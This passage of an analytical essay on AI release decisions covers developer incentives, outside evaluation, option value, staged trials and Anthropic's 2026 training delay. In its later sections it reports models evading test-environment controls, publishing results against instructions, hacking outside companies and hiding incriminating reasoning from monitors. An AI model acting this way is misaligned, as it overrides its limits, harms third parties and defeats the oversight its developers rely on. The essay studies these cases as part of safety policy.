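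The company also says that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones take the lead, has not yet arisen, but it judged that situation likely enough to prepare for. That may be reasonable, but it is a forecast about competitors by a company that would benefit from continuing. Without the forecast, the relative argument gives no reason to release a dangerous model. Williams and Freund argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

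### Should developers judge their own evidence?

A developer can judge its evidence honestly and still release models that outsiders would want it to withhold. Suppose society would lose 100 if the developer withheld a safe model and 1,000 if it released a dangerous one. Withholding the model is then better for society when *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The developer would lose 150 by withholding a safe model, because customers would go to rivals, but would bear only 300 of the loss from a dangerous one, so its own threshold is 150/450, or 33%. If everyone agrees that *p* is 20%, releasing the model is better for the developer but worse for society.

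Revenue may also affect how people interpret ambiguous evidence. When tests don't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the interpretation that allows a release is worth a lot of money. According to KBC, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute called OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra a welcome sign, but said safety should not be left purely to developers. He wanted independent, government-approved regulators to monitor and verify safety.

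The cancellation is also evidence for the other side, because it shows that a developer can decide against a planned release. Anthropic likewise restricted Mythos Preview, though its policy did not require this. But both companies could offer customers other models, so these decisions don't show what a developer would do if withholding a model threatened its survival.

A regulator won't necessarily strike a better balance. Officials usually get blamed for a disaster they allowed, but rarely for benefits the public missed. An official who counts the loss from withholding a safe model as 10 instead of 100 has a threshold of about 1%, and would block many models that society would be better off having. The regulator may also know much less about the model than its developer. One way to reduce both problems is to have independent evaluators assess the evidence and a public body decide how much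 risk to accept.

### What outside evaluators can check

Outside evaluators can repeat a developer's tests, try to get past its safeguards, and check whether its conclusions follow from its results. They can do more if they see unpublished evidence. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers get a risk report with almost nothing removed. They assess whether it contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, and whether the company was right to withhold parts from the public, and they identify where they disagree. They then publish their findings. They may write what they like, including criticism of how the company treated them, as long as they protect confidential information.

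The policy also requires reviewers to understand how tests can mislead and to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. These conditions address several of the problems that Ziosi and colleagues identified with company-chosen auditors.

But the policy requires an external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. The company's leaders and trustees decide whether a case meets both conditions, though the trust can also ask for a review. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, but the company may already have acted by then, and they can't block a release. A separate annual review by a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.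 Williams and Freund conclude that, for now, the company will effectively be judging its own work.

Some things are hard to check even with full access. A model that recognises a test can mislead an outside evaluator as well as its developer. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra could also manipulate the reasoning it displays to hide incriminating information, so reading that reasoning is a less reliable check. If the company allows it, outsiders can test whether security controls exist, but not whether the most capable attackers could defeat those controls. They also cannot confirm a developer's forecast of what its rivals will release unless the rivals cooperate.

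Independent evaluation also depends largely on developers' permission. KBC notes that developers take part voluntarily when the UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, so a developer could refuse or limit access to the model it was most worried about. A legal right of access would prevent this. It would also let the same evaluators examine several companies' models, which is necessary for an honest comparison between rivals and which no single company can do.

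Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The body could require its members to use the same tests and the same definition of acceptable risk, which would make it harder for each company to justify a release by pointing to the others. It would need the power to rule against its founders, and it would have no authority over developers that didn't join.

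## Staged and reversible release

A developer that can't tell whether a model is safe may still be able to release it in stages. It can start with a few users, watch what happens, and then widen access or withdraw the model. This helps only if problems appear early and the developer can still undo the release when they do.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists call the value of keeping a decision open *option value*, or quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes the choice between developing natural land and preserving it, and the economist Claude Henry published a related analysis the same year. Nobody can undo the development, but an owner who preserves the land this year can still develop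 it next year, perhaps knowing more about what would be lost.

Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights this year or next. Publishing this year brings an extra benefit of 10. From next year, published weights are worth 90 if the model is safe and −1,000 if it is hazardous. The model has a 2% chance of being hazardous. Before next year, research will reveal which it is, whatever the developer does.

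| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + 0.98 × 90 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 78.2 |
| Wait, then publish without looking at the research | 0.98 × 90 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 68.2 |
| Wait, then publish only if the model is safe | 0.98 × 90 = 88.2 |

An analyst who left out the research would publish now. The option value is 20, the difference between the last two rows, and including it reverses the decision.

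Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend the idea by arguing that a critic who thought this value could be negative had confused it with the overall advantage of waiting, which can be negative. In this example, waiting is better because the expected loss it avoids (20) is larger than the benefit it gives up (10). If the chance of a hazard were below 1%, the developer should publish at once, even though it could never take the weights back.

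Waiting gains nothing if the missing knowledge will never arrive. The OECD adds that waiting can also do damage, as when climate change continues while governments study it. The value of keeping options open can also matter less than disagreements about what is at stake. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but had much less effect than questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries.

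Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish between information that arrives whether or not a project goes ahead and information that comes only from going ahead. Biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. Having to act in order to learn strengthens the case for acting on a small scale. Similarly, an AI developer can test for known dangers before release, but it can't find out what a million users will try until they have the model.

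### A trial before full release

Suppose full release is worth 100 if a model is safe and −1,000 if it is hazardous. The developer could instead start with a trial involving a few users. This delays the benefits, so a safe model is worth only 90 in total. If the trial detects a hazard, the developer stops and the loss is 20. If the trial misses the hazard, the developer goes on to full release and the loss is 1,000.

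Let *p* be the probability that the model is hazardous and *q* the chance that the trial detects a hazard. The expected values are

$$\text{Full release}=100(1-p)-1{,}000p$$

$$\text{Trial first}=90(1-p)-20pq-1{,}000p(1-q)$$

Subtracting the first from the second shows that the trial is better when

$$980\,pq>10(1-p)$$

The left side is the loss that detection avoids, and the right side is the benefit lost to delay. At *p* = 2%, the trial beats full release only if *q*, its chance of detecting the hazard, is above 50%. At *p* = 10%, *q* only has to be above about 9%. But at 10% full release has a negative expected value, so the developer should also consider holding the model, which has an expected value of zero. The trial beats holding only if *q* is above about 19%.

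The rarer a hazard's warning signs are, the larger a trial must be to detect them. If a hazardous model shows a warning sign in one session out of 10,000, a trial needs about 7,000 sessions for an even chance of seeing one, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Each additional session adds less to the chance of detection, so a medium-sized trial may be the best choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some results about option value need modifying when the choice is a matter of degree rather than all or nothing.

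The example assumes that the trial itself can't cause the irreversible harm. If a share *r* of detections come too late to prevent the full loss, only *q*(1 − *r*) of the hazards count as caught. At *p* = 2% and *q* = 80%, the trial stops being worthwhile once *r* exceeds 37.5%. If every detection comes too late, the trial only delays the benefits. A small trial therefore suits a model that might give bad legal advice, but not one that might help its first malicious user start a pandemic.

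### Confidence that grows with use

Engineers have worked out how quickly a trial should grow. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much longer a system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, a period called the *confidence horizon*. This is a more modest question than whether the system meets a very strict failure rate.

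The assessor starts with a probability *P* that the system has no dangerous faults at all. If it does have faults, the assessor assumes the failure rate that gives the most pessimistic forecast. A very faulty system would already have failed, and a nearly perfect one probably won't fail soon, so the worst case lies in between. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have survived its use so far. The confidence that it will survive *k* times as much again is then at least

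$$\min_{0\le x\le 1}\ \frac{P+(1-P)\,x^{k+1}}{P+(1-P)\,x}$$

With *P* at 90% and *k* at 5, the worst value of *x* is about 0.7, and the confidence is about 94%. For 95% confidence that there will be no mishap, Bishop and colleagues calculate:

| Starting confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Further use, as a multiple of past use | Further time for a steadily growing fleet, as a multiple of past time |
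|---|---|---|
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 3 | 1 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 95% | 100 | 9.05 |

The last column is lower because a growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time, so the horizon in calendar time is (√(*k* + 1) − 1) times the time elapsed. A sudden expansion shortens the horizon. In one of the paper's examples, quadrupling production after five years cuts it from 7.2 years to 4.5.

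AI services can grow much faster than car fleets. If use of a model doubles every month, so does its total past use, and with *k* at 5 the horizon stays at about 2.6 months however long the clean record is. A sudden jump in use can shorten the horizon even more. After a month-long trial with 1,000 users, opening the model to a million equally active users would cut the horizon to less than four hours.

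Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that aircraft certification already works this way. About a thousand test flights can't show that an aircraft type will never suffer a catastrophic software failure over tens of millions of flights. But they may support confidence in the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying, and experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. They proposed this as an explanation and planned to check it with certifiers.

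Like other failure-free testing, Bishop and colleagues' method needs a stable system and a trial that resembles later use. One mishap destroys the confidence. The method also starts from a high probability that the system has no dangerous faults. That is plausible for a simple safety monitor on a factory vehicle, but Bishop and colleagues don't claim it for cars on public roads, and it would be even harder to defend for a language model. Most of the confidence has to exist before the trial begins. To be 95% sure that the system will run without a mishap for a hundred times as much operation as in the trial, the assessor must already be about 95% sure that it has no faults.

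### Trust balance and near misses

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) note that only large-scale use can show whether driverless cars are safe enough. They would allow deployment when the evidence supports an expectation of acceptable safety, even an uncertain one, provided the developer also tests as much as is practicable, follows sound engineering practice, uses feedback from the road to fix problems and reduce the uncertainty, and maintains a strong safety culture.

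Testing a self-driving car can miss rare dangers. Suppose there are 100 kinds of dangerous situation, each arising once in 100 million miles on average. A developer that collects 100 million miles of data will miss about 37 of them. Together, those 37 will arise about once every 2.7 million miles, so cars in wide use will meet them often.

Koopman and Wagner want developers to respond to near misses as well as crashes. If there are 50 near misses for every crash, a developer can learn from many of them before anyone gets hurt. They also warn against excusing poor initial quality by promising to fix it through updates.

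Koopman has since criticised staged deployment that relies mainly on a clean safety record. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk, argues that this exposes other road users to undue risk and that phased release of updates has the same problem. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a slide deck, makes the same objection and calls driverless "safety testing" unsafe. The first people to share the road with an untried car bear the risk before it has a record. Koopman suggests building up the safety case instead, so that each expansion requires a better argument as well as more miles. For an AI model, the developer would have to explain why dangers that didn't appear among 1,000 users won't appear among a million.

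### Signposts, triggers and if-then commitments

An *adaptive plan* sets out in advance how a decision will change as evidence arrives. For example, a city unsure how fast the sea will rise could build a low flood wall on foundations strong enough for a higher one. It would then measure the water level (the *signpost*) each year and start raising the wall when the water reached a set level (the *trigger*). The trigger has to be low enough to leave time for building.

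Suppose the developer of a released model can tolerate at most 80 cases of misuse a week, cases are doubling every week, and restricting access takes two weeks. The developer has to start restricting access at 20 cases a week, when the problem still looks small.

AI developers make *if-then commitments*, which say that if a model reaches a certain ability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place or stop. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares these commitments to early versions of a product, which a company tries out and improves. The commitments are often vague and poorly justified, but Karnofsky thinks that waiting for mature research could easily take decades. On this view, critics would do better to ask how often companies revise their commitments and whether the companies resolve the open questions they list.

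A company can also revise a commitment to avoid keeping it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4 that the company had promised. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. The timing counts in Anthropic's favour, because it made the revision months before it released Claude Opus 4. But an outsider who reads only the latest policy can't see what it replaced, so a developer that wants credit for learning should publish its reasons with each change.

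### Failures that appeared only in use

In 2026 OpenAI built a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods, and it disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The company allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around it. In one case, despite instructions to share its results only inside the company, it got past the controls on its test environment and published them on a public website. In another, it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions.

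OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged the actions they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and in July reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

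This trial had a high chance of detecting the failures, because they were frequent enough to appear among a few users and the monitoring recorded them. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI notes that its model won't necessarily repeat an action when replayed, and the exercise covers only failures the company already knew about. Replay is still an established technique, and Salako and Muhammad describe researchers using it to check safety monitors on recorded simulated driving.

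The trial also had effects that OpenAI couldn't reverse. It quickly withdrew the public post, but other people had already copied the method into their own work. More serious incidents soon showed that a trial can harm outsiders, at least through hacking, before the developer notices. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which had detected the intrusion itself. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among several such cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after a newspaper asked about it.

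In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, while it improved its safeguards. It also adopted an unusually clear rule for halting work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, they halt the process that caused it. They don't have to prove that the danger is real first. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

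### When nobody can recall the model

It makes sense to offer a model online first and consider publishing its weights later, because nobody can recall published weights.

But an online trial is a poor test of what people will do with their own copies, because they can remove the filters, retrain the model and use it where no one is watching. If the main hazard appears only after such changes, the trial has a low *q*, and at *p* = 2% a trial with *q* below one half isn't worth the delay. The developer could raise *q* by paying skilled teams to modify the model in a secure setting, as attackers would. This is the independent kind of learning, which doesn't require publication.

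This calculation leaves out two benefits of publishing weights. Users can rely on the model because the developer can't withdraw it, and outside researchers can study it freely. These are good reasons to publish a model whose worst failures are tolerable, but they don't outweigh a catastrophe that the developer couldn't stop.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

A developer can also pause before it starts training a model. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

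The delay makes most sense as time to do safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues, and had set up restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal. It is sensible to finish this work before training the model, since nobody can steal its weights before then.

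Amodei called a six-week pause "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison measures what Anthropic gives up, not how much time others gain. If a rival reaches the same capabilities first, governments and hospitals get no extra time to prepare. Some researchers also want a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

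Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. If a hidden problem appears about once in 30 days of monitored use, a 14-day wait gives a 37% chance of seeing it. The 60 to 90 days that Anthropic wants Congress to require of every leading developer would raise that chance to between 86% and 95%. But these figures apply only if people use the model during the wait in ways that would expose the problem. A tendency to sabotage capabilities research might not appear until the model starts doing that research.

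Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check either measure, because only Anthropic knew the original training date and it decides what counts as safety work. The essay accepts that something in the schedule did change, since the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Independent evaluators with access to Anthropic's records could verify the dates, but they would still have to judge which research was exempt.

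thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a more basic complaint, that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good choices can make the risks of AI very small. If six more weeks of work can't reduce the main risks, the pause has little option value, however carefully Anthropic observes it.

### Late harm, dependence and the price of waiting

A trial that reveals no problems is weak evidence about harm that takes time to appear. A model might write code with a subtle flaw that nobody exploits for a year. A criminal who finds a way past the safeguards during a small trial has a reason to keep quiet and use it after full release, when there are more victims. A longer trial helps catch harms that are slow to appear, but it doesn't help with an attacker who is waiting for it to end. Developers can partly counter that incentive to wait by paying well for reports of weaknesses.

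Withdrawal also gets harder as people come to depend on a model. Suppose withdrawing it during the trial would do 20 units of harm, and leaving a hazardous model in use would do 1,000. The developer should then withdraw it once the probability of a hazard exceeds 2%. If hospitals and businesses later build the model into their daily work, withdrawal might do 300 units of harm, which would raise the threshold to 30%. The developer could still withdraw the model, but would need much stronger evidence to justify doing so. Keeping the previous model available reduces the harm from withdrawal.

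Each stage also delays full release, which has drawbacks for the developer and for users. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that holding back Mythos probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". For users, RAND's study of driverless cars counted the deaths that waiting could cause. In the trial example, delay reduced the benefit of a safe model from 100 points to 90. At a 2% chance of a hazard, the developer shouldn't give up more than 20 points for a trial, even one certain to detect the hazard.
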